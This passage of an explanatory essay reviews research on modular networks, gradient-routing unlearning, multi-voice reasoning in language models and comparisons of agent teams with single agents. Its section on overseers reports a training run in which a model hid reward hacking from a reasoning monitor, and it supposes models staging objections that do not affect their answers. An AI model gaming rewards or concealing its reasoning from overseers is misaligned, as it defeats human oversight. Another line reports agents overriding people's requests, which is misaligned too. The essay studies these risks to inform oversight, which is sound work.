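The first modular network answered almost as well as the unified one, but its modules barely did what their names suggested. Its "count" module had access to features of the picture, so it could do much of the finding and filtering itself. The restricted version received only the boxes and their probabilities, so the earlier modules had to do that finding and filtering.

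A similar problem arose because language models represent each word in a way that reflects its neighbours. In "red car", the representation of "car" may already contain "red", so the "find" module can locate red cars by itself, leaving nothing for "filter" to do. To prevent this, Subramanian and colleagues blanked out the words that a module wasn't supposed to use. Both this remedy and the restricted "count" are forms of encapsulation, so in these networks, limiting the information a module received made its label more accurate.

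Together, the remedies lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points and raised agreement to 0.47, only about half of what was possible. Agreement also varied greatly between objects. "Find" scored 0.71 for dogs, which are common in the data, but 0.05 for safety pins.

The trade-off was less consistent when the networks answered questions about written passages. Adding a module that could answer without using the others raised the performance score from 60.8 to 63.5 but made the other modules less faithful to their labels. But giving some modules extra training on the right intermediate outputs reduced the error in those outputs from 11.2 to 6.5, and overall performance rose slightly.

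Modules that did their proper jobs did not always cope better with new combinations of those jobs. With passages, the extra training raised the score on unfamiliar types of question from 32.3 to 78.3. With pictures, however, the network whose modules agreed least with their labels tended to do best on new combinations. Good performance on unfamiliar problems therefore does not guarantee that the labels are right.

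### Confining knowledge to a removable part

Subramanian and colleagues influenced what the modules learned by restricting their inputs and training them on intermediate steps. A more direct approach is to control which training examples can change which weights. In ordinary training, each example changes a weight w by

Δw = −η · ∂L/∂w

where L is the network's error on the example and η sets the size of the step. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed multiplying this change by a number m that depends on both the example and the part of the network. In the simplest case, m is 1 where the example may change the weights and 0 where it may not.

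Researchers tested gradient routing on a small model that learned from children's stories. They added extra neurons, trained the model so that words from stories about trees and forests mainly changed those neurons, and then deleted the neurons. If they had labelled every such story, leaving the stories out of the training data would have worked better. But when they labelled only some of them, gradient routing removed more knowledge of forests than leaving out the labelled stories did. Gradient routing also made the model perform worse on other stories, and the more text they routed, the worse it performed.

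They call the likely explanation absorption. Once the extra neurons have learned about forests from the labelled stories, they also help to predict the unlabelled ones. This leaves fewer errors to correct on those stories, so training does less to teach the rest of the network about forests.

The team next tried to remove knowledge of virology from a model with 0.7 billion weights. They routed only 20 words and word pieces, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to a small region in the first eight layers. Deleting this region raised the model's error by 1.69 on virology text and 1.94 on ordinary text. After a little further training on ordinary text and two virology examples, the increases shrank to 0.182 for virology and 0.032 for ordinary text. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next word, so the typical probability fell by 17% for virology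 and 3% for ordinary text, which means the model lost more virology than general knowledge but kept most of both.

Gradient routing can also separate behaviours. In another experiment, a simulated agent moved around a five-by-five grid that contained a diamond and a ghost. The researchers wanted it to go to the diamond, but only some training episodes had labels showing which of the two it had reached. Ordinary training produced an agent that avoided the ghost in episodes with labels but went to a nearby ghost in episodes without them. Gradient routing used the labelled episodes to train one expert for reaching diamonds and another for reaching ghosts, and the researchers then ran the agent with the diamond expert alone. With labels on 5% of episodes, it did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as many labels. The grid was very simple, though, and the method works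 only if the agent still behaves sensibly after losing a part.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version that does less damage. Training examples on the unwanted subject can change only the removable part of the model. For some of the other examples, that part is switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without it. The researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and set aside about one thirty-second of its attention heads and one sixty-fourth of its other hidden units for biology. After they deleted that part, the model was worse at biology than models trained without the biology articles, and even than models trained without the articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment as well. Its general knowledge was also slightly worse, by about as much as if it had been trained with 5% less computation.

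The model was also slow to relearn the deleted knowledge. When Shilov and colleagues retrained it on biology, it took 350 steps to reach the level of an ordinary model. A model that had learned biology normally and then had it suppressed by a standard method needed only 50. The model that had never seen articles on biology or the related subjects also needed 350, so deleting the part removed the knowledge about as thoroughly as withholding the articles.

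Some knowledge still leaks into the rest of the model when labels are missing. To measure this, the team trained a smaller model on English and Spanish stories and tried to remove the Spanish. In one run, they left 144 million Spanish words and word pieces unlabelled. After deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 of them, or 0.7%. Larger models leaked less, but the largest in this test had only 64 million weights. Nobody can safely extrapolate from that size to commercial systems, and none of the models was capable enough for a direct test of dangerous abilities. A user can also supply the missing information in a prompt after it has been removed from the model.

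Other researchers have applied similar methods to individual memorised examples, or to already trained models by adding new neurons for the unwanted knowledge. Because EMO's experts form groups by topic, a developer might be able to switch off the experts for gambling or adult content in a product for children, but Wang, Bhagia and Min haven't tested this. Concentrating a safeguard in a few parts of a network makes it fragile, because anyone who can change the weights may be able to find and disable those parts.

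## Experiments on internal debate in reasoning models

Reasoning models often write as if several people were talking. A model working on a puzzle may ask a question, answer it, object to the answer and suggest something else. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026; a different team from the Kim and colleagues who compared layouts for agent teams) hypothesize that reinforcement learning leads models to simulate an exchange between differing perspectives, a "society of thought", and that this exchange partly explains why such models get more answers right. They cite Minsky's book as a forerunner. If they are right, a single network can learn to divide its work among something like parts, though the divisions would be in the text it writes rather than in the network's structure.

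### Finding the voices

The team gave six models 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and following instructions. The main comparisons were between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and between QwQ-32B and Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct. In each pair, the first is a reasoning model and the second is an instruction-tuned model descended from the same base model, trained to follow requests but not to reason at length.

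Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted four behaviours in each piece of written reasoning. Question-answering is a question followed later by its answer. A perspective shift is a move to a different idea or approach. A conflict of perspectives is a disagreement with or correction of an earlier statement, and a reconciliation is a combination of the conflicting views. Gemini's counts agreed well with a human rater's for conflict (0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement) and less well for question-answering (0.63).

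Reasoning models tend to write more, and a longer text has more room for all four behaviours. The team therefore estimated

P(behaviour occurs more than once) = β × (reasoning model) + γ × log(length) + (effect of the problem)

where "reasoning model" is 1 for the reasoning model and 0 for its counterpart. β is then the difference between the two on the same problem at the same length. For DeepSeek-R1 it was 0.35 for question-answering, 0.21 for perspective shifts and 0.19 for reconciliation. In other words, these behaviours were 19 to 35 percentage points more common. For QwQ-32B, the differences ranged from 29 to 46 points across all four behaviours. The behaviours were rare in every instruction-tuned model, whatever its size, and DeepSeek-R1 showed more of them on harder problems.

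The correction for length assumes that the behaviours increase with the logarithm of length in the same way for short and long texts. If a reasoning model rarely writes as briefly as its counterpart, there are few texts of similar length to compare, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. But the differences are large, and length is unlikely to explain all of them.

The judge also divided each text into voices and assigned each voice a personality and a field of expertise. It found five voices in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on one chemistry problem, including a sceptic who rechecked earlier assumptions and a pragmatist who considered the multiple-choice options. DeepSeek-V3 wrote a monologue on the same problem and got it wrong.

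To check the judge, Kim and colleagues gave it transcripts of 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated strongly with the true numbers (0.86). It assigned 82% of the text to the right person when there were two speakers, 76% when there were three and 69% when there were four. Its accuracy was 73% when weighted to match the number of voices it found in the models' reasoning.

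This check has a serious gap because every debate had at least two speakers. It measures how well the judge separates real voices, but not how often it finds several voices in one person's writing. A mathematician's rough notes would be a better test. They may be full of "no, that fails" and "what if", but we know one person wrote them.

### Turning up surprise

None of this shows that dialogue improves the answers, so the team also intervened inside a model. A language model's internal state at each word is a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild this list by adding together a few patterns from a large dictionary. Each pattern is called a feature, and researchers work out what it represents by looking at the texts where it is active.

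The team used DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a much smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, and a dictionary of 32,768 features. They chose one that is active on words such as "Oh!" and that a judge model described as a marker of surprise, realisation or acknowledgment. About 66% of the sampled texts in which it was active were conversations, a higher share than for 99% of features. They then steered the model by adding the feature to its internal state at every word:

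h′ = h + s·d

Here h is the original state, d is the feature's pattern and s is the strength. A negative s pushes the model away from the feature.

The test was Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. If the numbers are 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target is 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Out of 1,024 such problems, the model solved 27.1% without steering, 54.8% with s = 10 and 23.8% with s = −10. Positive steering increased all four conversational behaviours, and negative steering reduced them.

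This is good evidence that the feature affects accuracy, but weaker evidence that debate does, because the steered model may have just made more attempts. In one example, the model had to reach 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77. Without steering, it divided by 2.5 and multiplied by 1.5, neither of which it had been given, and then answered wrongly. With steering, it tried one combination after another, repeatedly writing "wait", until it found (46 + 54) + (52 − 77).

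Countdown rewards this kind of persistence because a correct solution is easy to recognise. Suppose a solver succeeds on a fraction q of its attempts, the attempts are independent, and it stops when it finds a solution. After k attempts its success rate is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With q = 0.271, that gives 47% after two attempts and 61% after three, so two or three attempts would be enough to double the score. The team controlled for length when measuring changes in conversational behaviours, but the 27.1% and 54.8% success rates are not adjusted for it. Steering also added nearly six checks of a result against the target per solution, compared with about one extra conflict of perspectives.

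Steering toward surprise raised the score by 27.7 points, but steering away from it lowered the score by only 3.3. If the model's ordinary successes depended heavily on this feature, suppressing it should have lowered the score more.

A fairer test of conversation in general used 300 randomly chosen conversational features and 300 non-conversational ones, each on 16 problems. The conversational features did better by 4.2 points. So conversational features may help in general, but much less than the one feature the team selected.

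Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, give another reason for caution. They took features that were much more active in reasoning than in ordinary text and tested whether they tracked reasoning. Depending on the set-up, 45% to 90% of the features became more active when the team inserted a few typical words into text without reasoning. For 248 of the remaining features, a language model wrote ordinary text that activated them and reworded the reasoning so that it no longer did, so none of the 248 passed the test.

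Ma and colleagues included the same 8-billion-weight model but didn't test the surprise feature, which has a more modest label than "reasoning". Their standard was also strict, since a few texts written to defeat a feature could make it fail. But they identify a real problem with interpreting steering. Turning up a feature for "wait" can make a model write "wait" more often and change what it writes next, even if the feature has nothing to do with weighing one view against another.

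### Rewarding only the answer

Kim and colleagues next asked whether dialogue would appear without any encouragement. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small base model, on Countdown with the reward

R = 0.9 × (correct answer) + 0.1 × (correct format)

This formula does not favour conversation. Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and question-answering and conflict became more common throughout. Perspective shifts increased until about step 160 and then declined, while reconciliation barely increased. By step 120 the judge found two personas, who referred to themselves as "we". That pronoun is weak evidence of a group, because mathematicians writing alone often use it.

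In a further experiment, the team trained models on worked examples before reinforcement learning. Some were trained on dialogues between two, three or four characters, and others on monologues solving the same problems. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the Qwen model trained on dialogues was right about 38% of the time, compared with 28% for the one trained on monologues. With Llama-3.2-3B, the figures after 150 steps were 40% and about 18%. It's unclear whether the advantage lasts. The paper's main text reports a higher final accuracy for dialogue, but a caption says that the two approaches eventually converge.

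The examples differed in more than the number of voices. In the sample dialogue, the characters reach 20 instead of 32, notice the problem and recalculate, while the sample monologue goes straight to the answer and verifies it. Models trained on the dialogues may therefore have learned how to recover from a mistake, which a single voice can also do. A third set of examples, in which one voice makes errors and corrects them, would help to separate the effect of multiple voices from the effect of error correction.

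The dialogue examples also helped with a very different task, judging whether political headlines were true. But that comparison was with a model given no examples beforehand, so it doesn't show that dialogue was better than monologue.

### When models change their minds

If internal debate improves reasoning, solutions in which a model changes course might be expected to do better than the rest. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, found the opposite. They collected more than a million pieces of reasoning from Qwen and Llama models during reinforcement learning, and a judge model looked for places where the model abandoned its strategy for a different one. This happened in about 6% of cases. The results for their smallest model were as follows:

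| Task | Solutions with a change of strategy | Correct without a change | Correct with a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptic crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Mathematics | 2.7% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Sliding-block puzzles | 14.3% | about 0% | about 0% |
| All three | 7.6% | 16.4% | 2.6% |

The bottom row exaggerates the harm of changing strategy, because most changes occurred in the sliding-block puzzles, which the model almost never solved anyway. A better comparison is between attempts at the same mathematics problem, where those with a change of strategy were still about 8 percentage points less likely to be correct. The advantage in crosswords was too uncertain to be strong evidence.

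DeepSeek-R1 showed a similar gap in mathematics, where 54% of solutions without a change were correct, compared with 20% of those with one. Changes were rare, appearing in under 0.3% of solutions in one analysis and 5% in another. Kim and colleagues reported frequent perspective shifts, but they used a much looser definition that counted any move to a different idea.

Even if changes of strategy often accompany wrong answers, they may not cause them, since a model may change strategy mainly when an attempt is already going badly. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also ran an experiment that avoids this problem. After the model had answered, they ran it again with a line telling it to reconsider. In mathematics, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right ones wrong.

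This fits the steering result quite well. Pushing a model to reconsider can improve its answers, even though a model that reconsiders on its own is usually having difficulty. But both results could occur without multiple internal voices.

### One network, many voices

The voices in a reasoning model don't closely resemble Minsky's mental agents, which are mindless and mostly unable to understand messages. They aren't modules either, because the same weights generate every voice, and each voice can draw on all the earlier text from the others. A debate between voices need not involve separate minds, just as one novelist can write a quarrel between two characters.

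Kim and colleagues don't take sides on whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind simulating a discussion. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), a follow-up essay from the same research group, goes further and says that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the accuracy advantage of reasoning models on hard tasks.

The experiments don't support such a strong claim. The steering experiment used one small model playing one arithmetic game. For the full-sized models, a correlational analysis attributed a little more than 20% of the accuracy advantage to social behaviours. A hard problem can produce both more dialogue and more of whatever else improves accuracy.

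Some indirect evidence also counts against the idea that reasoning models do well because they simulate other minds. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on questions about what other people believe or intend. Reasoning models weren't reliably better than ordinary ones, and making some of them reason harder lowered their scores. This evidence is indirect because keeping track of what a character in a story knows is a different skill from objecting to a step in one's own algebra.

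The results make it likely that reinforcement learning encourages models to question and check their work, often in the form of a conversation, but they provide little evidence that the network that produces the conversation has separate parts.

### What an overseer can learn from the argument

Written disagreement could help an overseer even if one network writes all of it. In the chemistry example, a reader can check the sceptic's objections and see that the multiple-choice options may have influenced the answer, neither of which would be possible from the answer alone.

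Reading a model's reasoning also helps to catch misbehaviour. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers had one language model monitor another for reward hacking on coding tasks. The monitor did much better when it could read the other model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions and outputs.

But this works only as far as the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it includes the considerations that actually produced the answer. The split-brain patient fluently explained why he had chosen a shovel, but his explanation had nothing to do with the real reason. A model could likewise write out a debate between two options when a factor it never mentions has already determined its answer.

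Training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to its behavior. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but solutions with signs of hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

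Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned. If the signs of hacking track the true number, there would be 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. The number of unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while an overseer who counted suspicious words would have thought hacking had fallen by more than half.

In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which makes the penalty the likely cause. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere, but Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

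Rewarding dissent could cause a similar problem. A developer impressed by the society-of-thought results might reward models for visible disagreement, hoping to make them more accurate and easier to read. The models could then learn to stage objections that have no effect on their answers. Kim and colleagues avoided this in their training runs by grading only the answer and the format. But ungraded reasoning can still be incomplete, since 11.2% of the hacks in Google's run went unmentioned at the start.

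An overseer can test whether an objection in a model's reasoning affects the answer by deleting it and letting the model continue from there. If the answer rarely changes over many trials, the objection probably had little influence. The test isn't conclusive because the model may raise the same objection again or take it into account without writing it down.

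## Experiments comparing teams of AI agents with single agents

Each agent in a team has its own instructions and its own record of what it has seen, so the agents are more separate than the voices in one model's written reasoning. Whether a team is more capable than a single agent depends heavily on what the single agent is allowed to do. For example, five agents that each answer a question three times produce fifteen answers, and a single agent might also improve if it could use as much computing.

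### Debate and voting

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a debate method inspired by Minsky's *The Society of Mind*. Several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and reasoning, and revise their own until they reach a common answer. On six sets of tasks, debate did better than either a single model reasoning step by step or a single model reflecting on its own work.

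But debating copies use far more computing than a single attempt, and they also produce several answers to choose from. To find out how much the talking contributes, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared debate with a simple majority vote. The vote used the answers that the same agents had given before they saw anyone else's. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, averages the results over 14 combinations of model and test:

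| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One agent, one attempt | 67.0% |
| Five agents, vote before debate | 74.7% |
| Five agents after debate | 71.5% |

Debate scored higher than a single attempt, but voting without discussion scored about three points higher than debate and used less computing.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also reanalysed nine studies to see how often this happens. Teams beat a single attempt in 123 comparisons that also included a vote, but in 53 of those they did not beat the vote. Across 474 comparisons with votes or with single agents on a matched budget, teams scored 4.2 points lower on average. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, though, so the average doesn't show how often teams lose in general.

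The gap nearly disappears when teams and single agents get the same number of thinking tokens, the words and word pieces that a model writes while reasoning. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave both the same number of thinking tokens to answer questions that require combining several facts. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's reanalysis, the teams scored 0.7 points lower than single agents on average. However, one "team" was a single agent revising its own work, and without it the other teams were 0.2 points ahead. The result is therefore weaker than the title suggests.

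### Why talking adds so little

If every agent receives the same question and none can look anything up, their discussion can't bring in new information about the answer. Let Y be the correct answer, X the question and H the full transcript of the debate. The agents produce H from X and some random choices, so

I(Y; H | X) = 0

where I measures how much H reveals about Y to someone who already has X. This doesn't make debate useless. A model rarely extracts everything a question implies, and further thought can help it extract more. But the agents could do that further thinking without talking.

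Debate can also make a good team worse. Suppose that in each round a fraction a of the wrong agents become right and a fraction b of the right agents become wrong. If p is the share of agents that are right, the share after one more round is

p′ = p + a(1 − p) − bp

and over many rounds p moves toward a/(a + b). With a = 0.1 and b = 0.05, that is two-thirds. A team that starts at 50% rises to 52.5% after one round, while a team that starts at 80% falls to 78%. Agents that are equally easy to persuade can therefore gain from debate on hard questions and lose from it on easy ones.

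Debate may weaken the reasoning even when the answers remain mostly accurate. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Shin (2026) tested several forms of debate for checking scientific claims against evidence. One form kept 88% of the accuracy of a model working without debate, but a score for how well the evidence supported the model's statements fell by 43%.

Discussion helps more when the agents start with different information. For example, if three agents each see one coin and have to say whether the total number of heads is odd, all three can work out the answer by sharing what they see, but any two of them could only guess.

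Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tried a harder version of this, in which five copies of a small Llama model had to choose among four candidates. All five agents saw four criteria that favoured a wrong candidate, and each also saw two of six further criteria that favoured the right one. After debating, they chose correctly 18.2% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A single agent that saw all the criteria chose correctly 92.5% of the time and used about a thirtieth of the tokens.

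The agents mostly failed to tell one another what they knew. They all mentioned every one of their private criteria in only 6% of cases. The deciding fact was somewhere in the system, but nothing brought it to where it was needed, which is the difficulty Fodor raised about the neighbour's knee.

### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

Agents do more than answer questions, so Kim and colleagues, who compared a single agent with four team layouts, used tasks that require an agent to act and respond to the results. They matched the total budget, which left each member of a team with less than a single agent would have. These are the average scores across their models, which ranged from small ones to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5:

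| Task | Single agent | Team with orchestrator | Best team layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 63.1% (orchestrator) |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% (direct messages) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% (direct messages) |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 51.1% (orchestrator and direct messages) |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% (no communication) |
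| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 34.6% (orchestrator and direct messages) |

Orchestrated teams did 80.8% better than single agents on financial analysis, the largest relative gain. The largest relative loss was 70.0%, on crafting, where non-communicating teams scored 17.0%. Averaged over all tasks and layouts, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents.

The records of the runs suggest why the extremes differ so much. In the financial task, one agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third assessed the effect on operations. The orchestrator then combined three reports that hardly depended on one another. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The lookup was instant and every agent could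 already see the inventory, so two of the three had nothing useful to do.

Simon's near-decomposability describes this contrast well, except that here it is the task that has to come apart. Engineers met the same constraint long ago when they divided programs among computers. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language model teams as distributed systems*, report that teams of language models follow the classical laws of distributed computing, with the structure of the task setting the limits. The best-known law of this kind is Amdahl's. If a fraction f of the work can be shared among N workers and the rest must happen in order, the work gets faster by a factor of

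1 / ((1 − f) + f/N)

Under Amdahl's law, ten workers finish a job that is 90% divisible 5.3 times faster than one worker would, but a job that is 20% divisible only 1.2 times faster. The law concerns time, not accuracy, but on a fixed computing budget, an agent with nothing useful to do uses up computation that another agent could have used to reason.

Kim and colleagues also tried to predict scores from measurable features of the model, the task and the team. Their formula fits weakly, with a cross-validated R² of 0.373, which means it accounts for about 37% of the variation among configurations it wasn't fitted to. Measures of coordination add little to the fit, since a simpler formula with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360. The full formula was better at ranking layouts, and it picked the best one for 87% of held-out configurations.

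Their most practical result is a rule of thumb that teams tend to help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time and to hurt when it succeeds more often. For 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task used to check the rule, it correctly predicted whether the best team would beat the single agent.

*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested the rule on customer service, where it did badly. A model played an airline, shop or telecom customer in about 7,950 conversations. Either a single agent handled the request, or an orchestrator talked to the customer with help from a database agent and a policy adviser. The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. In the two cases where the rule predicted that a team would help, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. With no limit on its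 budget, the team at best matched the single agent, and it used 5.5 times as many tokens.

But Yang and Shi's team had a serious flaw. Its orchestrator never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and when it ordered changes, the database agent failed to carry them out exactly as written about three-quarters of the time. Yang and Shi built a fix but didn't rerun the full experiment with it. Their results are good evidence against adopting this team, but weaker evidence against teams in customer service generally. Still, dividing the job made it possible to leave out the tool descriptions, which a single agent would have had.

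### What "17.2 times" measures

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for agents under an orchestrator. The first figure can't mean that independent teams fail 17 times as often as single agents, because single agents already failed 53.4% of the tasks.

The ordinary way to compare failures is

A = (share of tasks the team fails) / (share of tasks the single agent fails)

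Independent teams failed 63.0% of tasks overall, so for them A = 0.630/0.534, or about 1.18. For orchestrated teams, the overall figures give 1.01.

The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 come from a different measure, which Kim and colleagues estimated from the tokens in each run's records. It is meant to capture how much extra work results when one agent's mistake carries through to other agents or to the final output, with a single agent set at 1. Teams whose agents messaged each other directly scored 7.8, and teams that also had an orchestrator scored 5.1. The proposed explanation is that an orchestrator catches some mistakes when it reads its agents' work before using it, while independent agents' outputs are joined together unchecked.

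That explanation is plausible, but the numbers are weak evidence for it. Each layout has one value, applied to all six tasks, so the pattern is based on only five numbers. Once the formula included the other features of a team, error amplification didn't significantly predict performance. The safer conclusion is that independent teams did worse overall, succeeding on 37.0% of tasks compared with 46.3% for orchestrated teams.

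### Effective team size

The value of a vote among many agents depends on how independent the agents are. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) measures this independence with a formula that survey statisticians use when people in the same household give similar answers.

Suppose each of N agents is right with probability p, and let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' results. ρ is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. The share of agents that are right then varies from question to question with variance

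p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For a team of n independent agents, the variance would be p(1 − p)/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective team size:

n = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ten agents with ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent agents. Adding more hardly helps, because n can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here. Even a thousand such agents are equivalent to just under two independent ones. Thirty agents with ρ = 0.97 are equivalent to 30/29.13, or about one. Bertalanič and Fortuna measured roughly that level of agreement among copies of a small Qwen model on hard exam questions, before the copies had communicated.

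Extra rounds of debate make this worse, because agents tend to adopt the most common answer. If each agent reads k others per round for t rounds, and each majority answer it reads has a probability α of winning it over, then the correlation grows from its starting value ρ₀ to about

ρ = 1 − (1 − ρ₀)(1 − α)^(kt)

For ten agents with ρ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.05, two rounds in which each agent reads the other nine give kt = 18 and raise ρ to about 0.80. The effective team size falls from 1.8 to 1.2. The formula depends only on the product kt, so reading fewer colleagues over more rounds gives the same result if kt is unchanged. The approximation is meant for teams that already agree a good deal, and in experiments it was most accurate for those teams.

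In one experiment, 30 agents worked on arithmetic word problems with awkwardly large numbers. Debate raised their agreement from 0.51 to 0.78 and the team's accuracy from about 10% to 26.4%. In the control, agents that reread only their own previous answers reached 28.2%. The accuracy gain came from reconsidering answers, much as reasoning models improved when d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro told them to reconsider.

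Individual agents learned from debate. In teams of ten, agents switched from a wrong answer to a right one about 18 times as often as they switched from right to wrong. But the agents also became more alike, so the vote combined fewer separate opinions.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) found in *The Cost of Consensus* that debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as self-correction, with equal or lower accuracy. In the worst case, at least one agent had the right answer but the vote selected a wrong one on 32.3% of problems.

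Bertalanič and Fortuna mostly measured how often agents gave the same answer. High agreement isn't always a fault, because two agents that both know the answer will agree. When five copies of a reasoning model that scored 87% by itself debated, the correlation between them was 0.983, but the extra copies were mostly unnecessary rather than harmful. Agreement is dangerous when the answer is wrong. On the exam questions, 30 copies of the small Qwen model ended their debate unanimous and wrong 30% of the time. An overseer who took unanimity as a sign of reliability would often be misled, and the same problem arises when agents check one another's work.

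### Results from stronger models

Most of these debate experiments used models with seven or eight billion weights, far smaller than the leading models of late 2026. They also used questions with short answers, so they provide little evidence about how a team would perform on a project that takes days.

Communication between agents can help a great deal on long projects. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) let agents share files in a common folder without assigning them roles. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, a team of k agents solved as many tasks as 4k agents working separately. A team could also reliably solve a task that no single agent could solve.

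Park and colleagues also had four agents running GPT-5.6 Sol work together to write the smallest possible program that recognises handwritten digits with high accuracy. The team's program was 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best program from an agent working alone and 2,461 for the best known human solution.

These tasks differ from debate questions because the agents can tell when they have made progress, for example by checking whether a program got smaller. When one agent finds a trick that works, the others can test it and build on it right away, while agents working separately would each have to find it themselves. Park and colleagues report that independent agents may do better when computing is scarce or progress is hard to measure. Their main comparison is with separate attempts made in parallel, so it does not show how far one agent could get by working several times as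 long.

A team can also outperform a single agent by splitting a task into very small jobs. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes work in which researchers completed a million-step task without error by splitting it into one-step subtasks. No single agent came close. Voting on each step could make this possible. For example, an agent that gets one step in 10,000 wrong has practically no chance of a million correct steps in a row. If three such agents vote on every step and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about three times in 100 million, and the chance of a perfect run is about 97%. This is Hora's method of making watches, with a check on each sub-assembly before it goes into a larger one. But voting doesn't help with steps that all three agents get wrong.

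The division of work also has to suit the task. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* compares six automated ways of organising a team with one designed by experts. On a task with a lot of background material, the experts' division raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5, while the automated ones failed.

Results have been less dramatic in ordinary software work. Vals AI had GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 build applications, each as a single agent and as a team, at medium and maximum reasoning effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as the single agents. Their scores differed significantly from the single agent's in only one of the four comparisons, Sol at medium effort. Vals AI concludes that a team can improve performance, but that paying for more reasoning by one agent is an alternative worth considering.

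*Do More Agents Help?* (Lin, 2026) tested six team designs built on the older GPT-4.1 across ten sets of tasks. At most one of them beat a single agent with the same tools, and the other five scored 2.6 to 11.3 points lower than the single agent. In a separate comparison, a system in the style of Claude Code that decided how to divide the work during the task scored more than 20 points above the best fixed team. This could be a reason to let the system choose its own parts, as Sutton would advise, but the systems in this comparison weren't matched as closely as those in the main experiment.

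Teams also have trouble when their members work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai et al., 2026) tested frontier models on everyday jobs such as placing a group food order or sharing a computing budget. In all four settings, the group did worse when each person had their own agent than when one agent served everybody. Some agents overrode other people's requests, and larger teams tended to stall. Appointing a leader and stating clear priorities helped when agents shared a budget. For the food orders, stopping agents from ordering until they had read their messages worked better.

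### Whether diversity makes a team more intelligent

Minsky held that the power of intelligence comes from the great diversity of a mind's parts, not from any single perfect principle. Teams of identical models are a poor test of this claim, so the experiments with teams of different models are more relevant.

Models from different companies have different training, so they should make somewhat different mistakes. Let ρ_W be the correlation between agents from the same family of models and ρ_B the correlation between agents from different families. In a team of 30 with ten agents from each of three families, every agent has 9 relatives and 20 strangers, and the effective team size is

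n = 30 / (1 + 9ρ_W + 20ρ_B)

Bertalanič and Fortuna tested a team of 30 that mixed Qwen, Llama and Ministral models on the exam questions. Agreement was 0.879 within model families (ρ_W) and 0.834 between them (ρ_B), which gives an effective size of 1.17. For 30 Qwen models, agreement was 0.939, which gives 1.06. A second measure, based on how many different answers the team produced, rose from 1.12 for the Qwen team to 1.34 for the mixed team. Mixing families was the only change they tested that reliably raised the ceiling, but the gain was small for a team of 30. Models from different companies evidently still make very similar mistakes on exams.

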